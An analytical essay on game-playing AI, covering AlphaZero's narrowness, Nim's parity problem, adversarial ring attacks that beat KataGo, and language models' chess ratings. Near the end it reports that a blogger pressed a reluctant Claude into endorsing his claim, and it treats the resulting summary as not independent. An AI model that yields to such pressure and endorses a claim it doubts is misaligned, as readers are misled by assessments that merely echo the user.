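A program might have to be more general than Deep Blue if nobody gave it any chess knowledge. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, comes close to a test of this. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess but no opening book, human games or hand-written patterns (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). It began by playing at random and learned from games against itself, using a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions.

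After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. Training ended after nine hours, and the two then played 100 games. AlphaZero won 28 and drew the other 72.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and made up the difference by concentrating on the most promising lines. Raw speed therefore can't explain its result, though it partly explains Deep Blue's. Silver and colleagues call this selective search arguably more "human-like", and it is close to what Newell and Simon thought strong play would need. That makes AlphaZero a better test of the old argument than Deep Blue.

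Yet the resulting chess player was still narrow. The same method, with almost the same settings, also produced programs that beat the best existing ones at shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but the researchers trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero also used an exact statement of the rules, both to work out the position after each move in its search and to recognise when a game had ended. The researchers also chose, for each game, how to represent the board and moves as grids of numbers for the network.

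AlphaZero needed far more practice than a person does. It played 44 million games of chess in training. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero played roughly 240 times as many.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet's account explains how Deep Blue and AlphaZero could be so strong yet so narrow. He argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a task they know in advance by giving the system enough prior knowledge or training data. Most of the work on Deep Blue went into supplying prior knowledge, while AlphaZero could generate unlimited training data for itself. Neither approach necessarily makes a system better at unfamiliar tasks.

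He gives the extreme example of a program that is only a huge table of situations, each stored with a good response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its response. With enough entries, it could do well at any video game, because its developer can generate as many situations as it needs. Adding entries would keep raising its score but wouldn't make it any better at handling situations unlike those in the table.

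Chollet cites the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

If developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more knowledge or practice, then a measure of intelligence has to account for both. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the test situations differ from those it practised on. Suppose two programs start with similar knowledge, and each gets 50 practice games at each of ten board games that neither the programs nor their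 developers have seen before. The one that ends up playing better is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, even if the other would win every game of chess between them because it had already played 40 million.

Hackett objects that nobody can measure this efficiency fairly across very different systems. A person starts with whatever evolution has built in, while a language model starts with a vast amount of text, some of which may describe the kind of puzzle in the test. No common unit exists for measuring these starting points. Hackett points to the ARC Prize, a competition based on Chollet's puzzle test, which limited entrants' computing resources but ranked entries in 2024 and 2025 by score alone. The 2025 winners modified a rival team's system and got ahead mainly by generating more and better practice puzzles, which looks much like gaining skill from extra training data rather than from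 more efficient learning.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank systems by Chollet's definition, but a much smaller one for his explanation of chess, because we don't need a precise unit to see that 44 million games is more practice than a person gets.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more basic doubt about whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently. For judging capability, it probably doesn't. A system that needed an enormous amount of data to learn law, programming and medicine would score badly on efficiency, but it could still do all three, and its users might not care how it had learned them. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right measure when skill at the task is all anybody wants. Chess programs had neither kind of generality, since they learned inefficiently or not at all and could only play chess.

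Some people also complain that critics of AI keep changing what counts as intelligence. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that this complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. The intelligence was in the researchers who worked out how to build a chess program, and the program was its product. This seems right for Deep Blue, but it fits AlphaZero less well, because AlphaZero found its own strategies, including the most common human openings, without being shown them.

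### What chess skill says about people

Inferring general intelligence from a machine's chess skill seemed sound because people often make a similar inference about each other. Chollet explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it. He says we can "safely assume" that such a person is intelligent.

The data give this only modest support, at least when comparing one person with another. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) At that correlation, someone whose chess skill is two standard deviations above the group's average would be expected to have cognitive ability only about half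 a standard deviation above average, or about 7 IQ points.

Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had a correlation with chess skill of 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults. The correlation was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. One plausible reason is that quick learners get ahead early, and years of study matter more later. Ranked players also differ less in skill, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

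It is much safer to conclude that a strong human player can also hold a conversation, find the way home and learn a new card game, because nearly all people can, including those who play chess badly. Skill at chess adds almost no further evidence. When the player is a machine, we lack that background knowledge, so the chess result is the only evidence that it can do these other things.

The modest correlation among people also depends on how they learn. Suppose chess skill depended only on learning speed multiplied by the number of games played. Among people who had all played about 10,000 games, the fastest learners would be the best players, so a chess tournament would be a good test of learning speed. A program that learned a thousand times more slowly than the group's average, but played 44 million games, would be as skilled as an average person who had played 44,000. It would beat most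 of the group despite being by far the slowest learner. A program with hand-written chess knowledge could play well without having learned anything, so its skill wouldn't indicate learning speed either.

Research on chess lessons suggests that even in people, getting better at chess does little for other abilities. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Sala and Gobet found that schoolchildren who took chess lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation on tests of mathematics, reading and other cognitive skills. However, almost none of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the gains could have come from novelty or extra attention. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), by the same researchers, reported that better-designed experiments tended to find smaller effects. If chess lessons do little for a child's other abilities, the correlation between chess skill and intelligence probably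 exists mostly because able people learn chess more easily. In that case, there is little reason to expect that making a program better at chess will make it better at anything else.

Psychologists say a test has external validity if its results still mean the same thing outside the setting where its makers checked it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a written intelligence test that works well for people. A dog would score zero on it, partly because dogs can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. Chess misled people in the opposite direction, because machines could play it well without the general intelligence it was taken to show.

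### What chess research contributed

The best defence of the effort that went into chess research is that it produced methods that were useful elsewhere. Newell and Simon were already making this point in 1964. In the programs of their time, only certain parts were specific to chess, such as the rules that proposed moves and the formula that scored positions. The overall scheme of searching a tree of possibilities, with rules of thumb to keep it small, was "quite general", and programs that proved theorems used similar schemes.

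Learning by self-play has since spread beyond board games, though this is only partly due to work on chess. AlphaZero's method came from a program for Go, and researchers then applied it to chess and shogi. As late as 2019, Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), by Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind, described AlphaTensor, which they built on AlphaZero. They treated the search for a quicker way to multiply two grids of numbers as a one-player game in which a shorter calculation earns a better score. For four-by-four grids, in a form of arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49.

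AlphaTensor had to be trained on its own problem, and a network that had learned chess would have been no use for it. The defence therefore supports only part of what Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped for in 1958. Work on chess did teach researchers something about solving problems by machine, but it taught them less about human thought. Newell and Simon wrote that programs searching thousands of positions were almost certainly working quite differently from people. Results in shogi, Go and matrix multiplication showed how widely AlphaZero's method applied, which its match against Stockfish could not have shown.

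## Why does the method that mastered chess fail at Nim?

AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go with hardly any changes, but it does badly at Nim, a game with much simpler rules. Mathematicians know the best move in every Nim position, so researchers can mark each of a program's moves right or wrong, which they can't do for most chess positions.

### The rules and the solution

Nim starts with several heaps of matches. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from any one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess is not impartial, because White can't move Black's pieces.

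Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. It uses the nim-sum, the result of adding the heap sizes in binary without carrying. Take a game that starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, written [1,3,5,7,9]:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

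A digit of the nim-sum is 1 if its column contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Here the nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is 9.

A player who leaves a nim-sum of 0 can always win. The opponent has to change one heap, which changes at least one digit, so the nim-sum is no longer 0. The player can always bring it back to 0 on the next move. The empty board has a nim-sum of 0, so the player who keeps returning the nim-sum to 0 will take the last match. In [1,3,5,7,9], only the heap of nine has a 1 in the 8s column, so the winning move has to come from that heap. The other four heaps have a nim-sum of 0, so the only winning move is to take all nine matches.

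Nim is also central to the theory of other impartial games. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size. Working out that size can be very hard, though, so a program that mastered Nim would not automatically master the other games.

### How AlphaZero-style training works

Bei Zhou and Søren Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim in *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026). Its policy network estimates the probability that each legal move is the best one. Its value network rates the position from −1 to 1 by how likely the player to move is to win. A tree search uses both networks to look ahead.

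Before each move, the program runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The value network scores that position, and the score goes into a running average for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

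where Q is the move's average score so far, P is its probability from the policy network, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have passed through the position. The factor c sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has rarely tried.

The policy network therefore strongly influences which moves the search explores. After 10,000 simulations, √N is 100, so an untried move with a probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of 20c. One with a probability of 0.0001 gets only 0.01c, and the search may not explore it even if it wins.

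The program usually plays the move that the most simulations tried. After it plays a game against itself, training adjusts the policy network towards the search's choices and the value network towards the game's result. In chess, the search finds better moves than the policy network suggests, training teaches the network to suggest those moves, and the next search starts from better suggestions. But this cycle works only if the networks can learn something useful from early games, which both sides play badly.

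### Why parity is hard to learn

Each digit of a nim-sum depends on whether a count is odd or even, which is called its parity. Riis (2024) isolates this difficulty in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* by considering boards with one heap of two matches and many other places that hold either a single match or nothing. The only winning move is to take both matches from the heap of two if the number of single matches is even, and to take one of them if it is odd.

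If a player can see every place on such a board except one, which is equally likely to hold a match or be empty, each of the two moves is equally likely to be the winning one. In chess, someone who could see only half the board and found White a queen ahead there could make a decent guess about who was winning. Neural networks tend to learn by gradually combining partial clues like this, but with parity, an incomplete count gives no clue to the answer.

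Self-play adds a problem because game results are unreliable labels. If a player blunders in a winning position and loses, the network is trained to treat that position as lost. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network no better than chance at determining the parity of even moderately long strings of digits.

Networks may still be able to represent the solution. Riis proves that one restricted type, with a fixed number of layers and tight limits on its weights, can't choose the winning move once the board is large enough, but the proof doesn't cover ordinary networks. He also shows that a recurrent network, which reads its input piece by piece and keeps a memory, could compute the nim-sum by updating a running total after each heap. Zhou and Riis had used a recurrent network, partly because it can in theory compute parity. They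 call the problem a "representational bottleneck", but their network could probably have represented the right strategy, and training failed to find it.

### Results on five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis trained separate programs on three Nim boards: [1,3,5,7,9], [1,3,5,7,9,11] and [1,3,5,7,9,11,13]. A heap that starts with nine matches can later have any size from zero to nine, so each added heap multiplies the number of possible positions.

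| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Value network's accuracy | about 90% | over 60% | near 50% |
| Policy network | well above random | smaller advantage | close to random |
| Self-play Elo rating | rose quickly | rose more slowly | levelled off after about 420 rounds |

The value network's accuracy is the share of positions in which it correctly predicted whether the player to move could win. The Elo ratings come from games between each new version of a program and all its earlier versions. With seven heaps, the rating rose for a while even though the networks performed close to chance. A new version can beat an old one just by making fewer blunders, and near the end of a game so few matchsticks remain that the search can find the right moves with little help from the networks.

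A coin toss is too low a baseline for the accuracy figures. Zhou and Riis tested the five-heap value network on every possible position. The player to move loses only if the nim-sum is 0, which is true in 384 of the 3,840 positions. (The last heap must have fewer than eight matches, which is true for eight of its ten possible sizes. Exactly one of the fourth heap's eight possible sizes then gives a nim-sum of 0.) A network that always answered "win" would therefore score 90%, about the same as the trained one. Unless the researchers gave losing positions extra weight, which they don't mention, this figure is not evidence that the network had learned Nim.

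Always answering "win" would score about 92.5% on random six-heap positions and 93.6% on seven-heap ones, so the networks trained on those boards did much worse than this simple rule. They may have missed it because about half the positions in their training data are labeled "loss", since the winner's and loser's turns alternate in every game. The policy results are better evidence, because the researchers compared the network with random moves and its advantage clearly shrank as the board grew.

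At the five-heap start, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which is to take all nine matches from the last heap. Removing two matches from the heap of seven gives [1,3,5,5,9], where the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine. There, the policy network gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The search still hadn't found the win after about 4.2 million simulations, more than a thousand for every position in the game. The reported percentages imply that only about nine of those simulations tried the winning move. The value network correctly rated taking eight as bad, but the search then turned mostly to other losing moves.

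In one six-heap position, [1,3,3,5,4,10], the four moves that the policy network rated highest all lose. Search corrected this after 65,536 simulations, ranking first the right move, taking all ten matches from the last heap. That is about a thousand times the 60 simulations the program used in play.

At the seven-heap start, the policy network gave nearly equal probabilities to all 49 moves, and the value network scored all the resulting positions close to 0. Even after 4.2 million simulations, two of the three winning moves had each received only about 1% of the simulations. The third winning move is to take three matches from the heap of nine, but the paper lists it as taking seven and doesn't report how often the search tried taking three.

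### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis propose two measures of how well a program has mastered a game. A program is a champion if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position.

A program can meet the champion measure while having learned very little about the game. One example is the board [2,1,1,...,1], with one heap of two matches and, say, a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both matches from the heap of two. After that, every turn removes a single match, so neither player has a real choice, and the first player takes the last one. A program that had memorised that opening move would win every game it started. If it took over a game with the heap of two intact and some of the single matches gone, the right move would depend on whether the number of single matches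 left was odd or even, and the memorised move would be right only about half the time.

The five-heap program comes close to this description, because it plays the start correctly but fails in a position that differs by only two matches. The seven-heap program is neither a champion nor an expert, since it can't find a winning first move. Its Elo rating rose only because it was beating its own earlier versions, which is much easier than beating every opponent.

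Zhou and Riis looked for similar gaps in chess by examining Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. In one position, White can force checkmate in two moves by first giving up the queen. Leela's policy network gave that move a probability of 16% and a different move 61%, but the search found the checkmate in less than a millisecond, after examining 15 positions. Zhou and Riis also built a position in which the remaining moves imitate a small game like Nim. The policy network gave a losing move 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%, but the value network judged the winning move correctly and the search soon chose it.

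In a position from a real game between Leela and Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela missed it even after searching more than a million positions. A conventional chess engine would typically find the checkmate almost at once.

These positions show that a very strong chess program can have blind spots, but they are weaker evidence that parity causes them. The researchers chose the positions, so we can't use them to estimate how common such mistakes are. Only the position built to resemble Nim clearly involves parity, and in that one the search corrected the mistake almost immediately. The missed checkmate in five is the most serious failure, but the paper doesn't show that parity caused it.

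### Does parity explain the failure?

A program could fail at Nim because parity is hard for neural networks, because self-play produces poor training data, or because its designers chose bad settings. Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments on five heaps to distinguish between these explanations.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced both networks with tables that stored a separate entry for every position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables reached about 80% accuracy. That was roughly twice the policy network's accuracy at choosing moves, so self-play and search must have produced useful training data that the network failed to learn from. The table that predicted the winner did no better than the network it replaced. A table also can't apply what it learns about one position to another, so this approach would stop working on boards with too many positions to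 visit.

The other experiment changed the rules so that each player could take matches only from certain heaps. One player had the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other had those of 3 and 7. Parity no longer matters, and the best strategy is to take one match at a time so that your own supply lasts as long as possible. The policy network learned this within ten rounds of training.

Zhou and Riis take this as support for their claim that parity is the main obstacle. The experiment makes a basic fault in their program unlikely, but the new game is easier in almost every way. Taking one match is always a best move, so a network could learn the strategy while ignoring nearly everything about the position. A better comparison would be a game that requires attention to the whole board but doesn't depend on parity.

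In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. A computer program called a solver can calculate the exact value of every move. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used a solver to check an AlphaZero-style program. In 60 games against itself, the program chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in every game, usually within the first few moves. On 56 positions reached by random play, it chose a best move only 58.9% of the time. The solver counts even a slower win as a mistake, but some mistakes were more serious. In the sample game that the researchers analysed in detail, the program's moves shifted the position between winning, drawn and losing.

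Parity therefore can't be the only reason this kind of training falls short of perfect play. In the Connect Four games, the solver judged 814 positions lost, but in 117 of them (14.4%) the player to move went on to win because the opponent made a mistake. Training on those games would have labelled all 117 positions wrongly.

Kong and colleagues also tested Chomp, an impartial game played on a grid. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. On square boards, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and left column, then mirroring each of the opponent's moves in the other line. The program found winning moves throughout the sample games on square boards. On a 9-by-10 board, where that plan doesn't work, it got the first move wrong in every game, and when a winning move existed, it chose one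 only 60.9% of the time.

### Giving the network more help

A network can learn much more of Nim if it sees the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just left [3,5,6], which has a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent takes one match from the heap of five, leaving [3,4,6]. Because the previous nim-sum was 0, the player can work out the new one from the changed heap alone, without using the whole board. Adding 5 and 4 in binary without carrying gives 1, so the player needs to reduce another heap so that its old and new sizes also give 1. Taking one match from the heap of three works, because 3 and 2 give 1, and the nim-sum of [2,4,6] is 0.

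Riis tested this idea with 20 heaps of up to 15 matches. He trained two networks on a million positions, with the winning moves supplied. The network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, while the one that also saw the previous position reached more than 99.99%. The second network's accuracy stayed near 54% for part of training before rising further. Almost all its mistakes at that stage were in the last binary digit of the change it had to make, so it had already learned most of the rule.

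This is a large improvement, but on an easier problem. In every example, the previous position had a nim-sum of 0, so the network never had to find a winning move at the start of a game or recover from its own mistake. It also learned from correct answers supplied by a teacher. Riis says he has not shown that a program could learn the rule through self-play.

The extra information may not help in other games. When Kong and colleagues gave their Chomp program the last three positions, its rate of choosing winning moves on the 9-by-10 board fell from 60.9% to 48.3%. One move in Chomp can remove a large block of squares, so comparing two positions doesn't reveal a simple rule as it does in Nim.

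Adding the solver's best moves to the training helped the program much more. On a 10-by-11 board, it then played 60 games from the normal start without a mistake. But on 35 positions reached by random play, it found a winning move in only 29, a failure rate of about one in six that the perfect games had not revealed. This fits the difference between the champion and expert measures well, although 35 positions are too few for a precise estimate.

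### How far the Nim result reaches

Zhou and Riis trained new networks for Nim rather than testing AlphaZero's chess network, which couldn't take a Nim position as input. Their result is therefore about the training method, whose success in chess, shogi and Go was a poor guide to its performance in Nim. A language model is a different case, because its training data may include explanations of the nim-sum.

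The experiments were also small. Zhou and Riis ran their simulations on eight processors. They appear to have generated 100 games in each of about 500 rounds, or some 50,000 games per program, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. They found that adding layers to the network made training unstable and that common search settings worked badly, so a different network or better settings might have improved the results. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out an AlphaZero-style program mastering Nim.

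With enough computing power, a program could probably memorise all 645,120 positions of the seven-heap game. It could not do so for Riis's boards of 20 heaps, which have 16^20, or about 10^24, positions. Zhou and Riis suggest that AlphaZero-style programs can handle boards with fewer than ten heaps, but this is partly a prediction, since they tested no more than seven.

Nim is not hard for computers in general. A conventional program could solve all three tested boards exactly, either by working backwards from the empty board or by calculating the nim-sum. A person who had never heard of the nim-sum would probably also play badly on seven heaps. It is somewhat unfair to present the result as an AI failing at a children's game, since children don't usually play Nim perfectly either.

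Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, said in its announcement of the paper that the results don't diminish what self-play programs have achieved in chess and Go. That seems right, because playing those games well is an achievement even if the programs don't find the best move in every position.

### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

A lack of computing power can't explain the failures of KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned through AlphaZero-style self-play and is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary games.

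Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned from its own moves. It could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Their first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this attack by restricting when KataGo could pass, and then trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 simulations per move. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated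 its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

More search reduced the problem but did not solve it. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would easily beat the amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent such a circle, because the formula predicts every result from the difference between two players' ratings. If the amateur has a higher rating than the adversary, and the adversary a higher one than KataGo, the amateur should beat KataGo too. KataGo's rating accurately summarized its games against ordinary opponents, but it didn't show that KataGo was vulnerable to an opponent of this kind.

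The adversary starts from the normal opening position and makes only legal moves. Under Zhou and Riis's definition, a champion has to do well against any opponent, so KataGo fails even the champion measure. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

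KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later defences. KataGo's developers had kept adding attack positions to its training, yet a new adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move with a different attack, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

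The researchers also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the defence made this attack much less effective. The adversary from the last round did better against heavy search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 simulations.

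Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small, overlapping patches and might have trouble following a large ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top professionals, but an adversary using a ring attack beat it in 78% of games. The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistakes.

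The ring attack has no obvious connection with parity, and beginners can easily learn to defend against it, so it is a different problem from Nim's. In both cases, though, success against similar opponents hid large gaps in what the program could do. Finding those gaps took much more computing power than closing them. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

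## What does a language model's chess rating say about its general ability?

AlphaZero and KataGo could only play the games their developers trained them for. A general-purpose language model learns chess from its training text and can also write programs or answer legal questions. Its chess rating might therefore be better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's results were. But these ratings have been erratic, and a model from 2023 still outplays many of its successors.

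### The odd case of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

In 2023, people on the internet discovered that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model built to continue ordinary text, played chess at roughly the level of a skilled human. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist and casual player, reported that it could beat him. GPT-4, which was more capable in most other ways, couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

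The instruct model may play better than chat models because OpenAI trained it on unusually many game records. Training a model to chat may also make it worse at chess, or chat models may play badly because of how people ask them for moves. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, but *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) compared open models on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles, and its results are relevant to all three explanations.

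The evidence is strongest for training data. ChessGPT is RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion parameters, after further training on chess games, puzzles and websites. RedPajama found the best move in 1.2% of test positions and ChessGPT in 27.9%. The share of legal moves rose from 19.3% to 83.7%.

Tang also trained a model, KinGPT, only on chess positions and their best moves. It has 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth of ChessGPT's size. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found the best move 81.7% of the time. Another version, trained on 54,681 positions from games between chess engines, found it 2.2% of the time, and most of its moves were illegal. Because the second version had less than 1/200 as many positions, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the kind of data and how much from the amount.

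Chat training seems to matter less. ChessGPT found the best move in 27.9% of positions without chat training and 21.3% with it, a much smaller difference than Carlini saw. Some later chat models also play well.

Prompts can have large but unpredictable effects. When Tang told the models how many moves they needed for checkmate, the share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMa, a general model, but fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama, although the two are the same size and were trained on the same text. ChessGPT's makers had reported that such a hint raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%, but in Tang's test its accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%.

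### Ratings in November 2026

A public rating list covers more than a hundred combinations of model and reasoning setting. It uses Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The models play each other and a few "anchors", programs with fixed ratings that tie the scale to people's ratings in slow games on the website Lichess. The anchors include an ordinary chess engine, two networks called Maia that imitate human players, and a program that moves at random. A model receives the position in two notations, along with the moves so far. It gets one retry after an illegal move and forfeits after a second illegal move.

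In November 2026 the highest-rated language model was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2243 on medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it answers. GPT-6 Astra (high) was rated 1996. The old gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was rated 1643, about level with the weaker Maia network, while GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was rated 501 on its highest setting. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo was rated −500, and fewer than half of its first attempts at a move were legal.

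Many of these ratings depend on few games. Gemini 4 Carbon had played 13, which gives a 95% interval from 2038 to 2449. Its rating is also the highest of more than a hundred, so some of its lead is probably luck. The instruct model had played 118 games, with an interval from 1545 to 1741, and GPT-5.5 had played 55, with an interval from 359 to 643. GPT-5.5 therefore almost certainly played worse than the instruct model under these conditions. It may not have been better than the random mover, whose rating of 400 is within GPT-5.5's interval.

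That 400 is a convention, chosen because Lichess doesn't allow lower ratings, so ratings near the bottom of the list are a poor guide to how the models would do against human beginners. The list's maker also expects the models to perform below their ratings against people, because people are better at finding and exploiting an opponent's systematic weaknesses.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number per model, giving a rough measure of general ability to compare with chess ratings. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its brief of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169.

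| Model | Epoch index | Chess rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | −16 | −104 to 73 | 195 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | 1085 | 688 to 1482 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 169 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 174 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |

The two measures broadly rise together in these four rows, though the order of the last two is uncertain because Fable 5.2 had played only 11 games. But the models span more than two years in which AI improved at almost everything, so nearly any two tests would show a similar pattern. The reasoning setting also matters a great deal, since GPT-5 was rated only 201 with minimal reasoning. The table also leaves out models that don't fit the pattern. The instruct model from 2023 has a higher chess rating than GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 has a much lower one than its predecessor.

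### Why two chess tests disagree about GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 does far better on a separate test, ChessBench. In the test's July results, summarised by Anthropic's Claude in *ChessBench* (2026), it ranks second with an Elo rating of 1119, just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149.

The two tests disagree about both the gaps between models and their order. Their ratings could easily differ by a constant because they have different pools of players, but a constant would leave the gaps and the order unchanged. On ChessBench, Gemini is 30 points above GPT-5.5, so it should score about 54% against it. On the public list the gap is 1,677 points, so Gemini should win practically every game. ChessBench also has GPT-5.5 about 100 points above Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the public list has it about 1,500 points below.

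Reasoning effort is an unlikely explanation. The public list includes GPT-5.5 on five settings, and its ratings range only from 103 to 523.

Illegal moves are a more promising one. ChessBench's "coherence" score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.5 scores 0.890, so at least 89% of its games must have had no illegal moves. On the public list, at the highest setting, 96.8% of its first attempts at a move were legal. If every move carried the same independent risk of being illegal, only about 27% of 40-move games would have no illegal moves (0.968^40 ≈ 0.27). GPT-5.5 apparently follows the rules much better in ChessBench's harness than in the public list's.

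Illegal moves can't account for all of GPT-5.5's low rating. On the public list, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.5 on low effort both made a legal move on the first attempt 98.0% of the time, yet Grok was rated 1269 and GPT-5.5 was rated 523. GPT-5.5 must also have chosen worse moves or made its errors at worse times.

In its summary, Claude attributes language models' weak play to a failure to keep track of the board. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of them. But every version of Claude Opus on the public list made legal first attempts at least 85% of the time without being given the legal moves. Unless the 8% counts something else, the set-up must have caused much of that failure. Even with the list, Claude Opus made illegal moves 27% of the time, so it also has some problem besides working out which moves are legal.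 The summary isn't an independent assessment either. In the blog post that includes it, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, Jonathan (2026) describes pressing a reluctant Claude to support the claim.

Some difference between the harnesses therefore most likely explains the two different assessments of GPT-5.5, though neither source identifies it. Running GPT-5.5 through both harnesses against the same opponents would show whether this explanation is right.

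A rating can also depend on how it is calculated. ChessLLM's developers reported a rating of 1788 for the language model, which they had trained on chess positions. Tang calculates its performance rating as 1530 by the standard method. For both figures, the model had up to ten attempts at each move.

### Illegal moves and weak play

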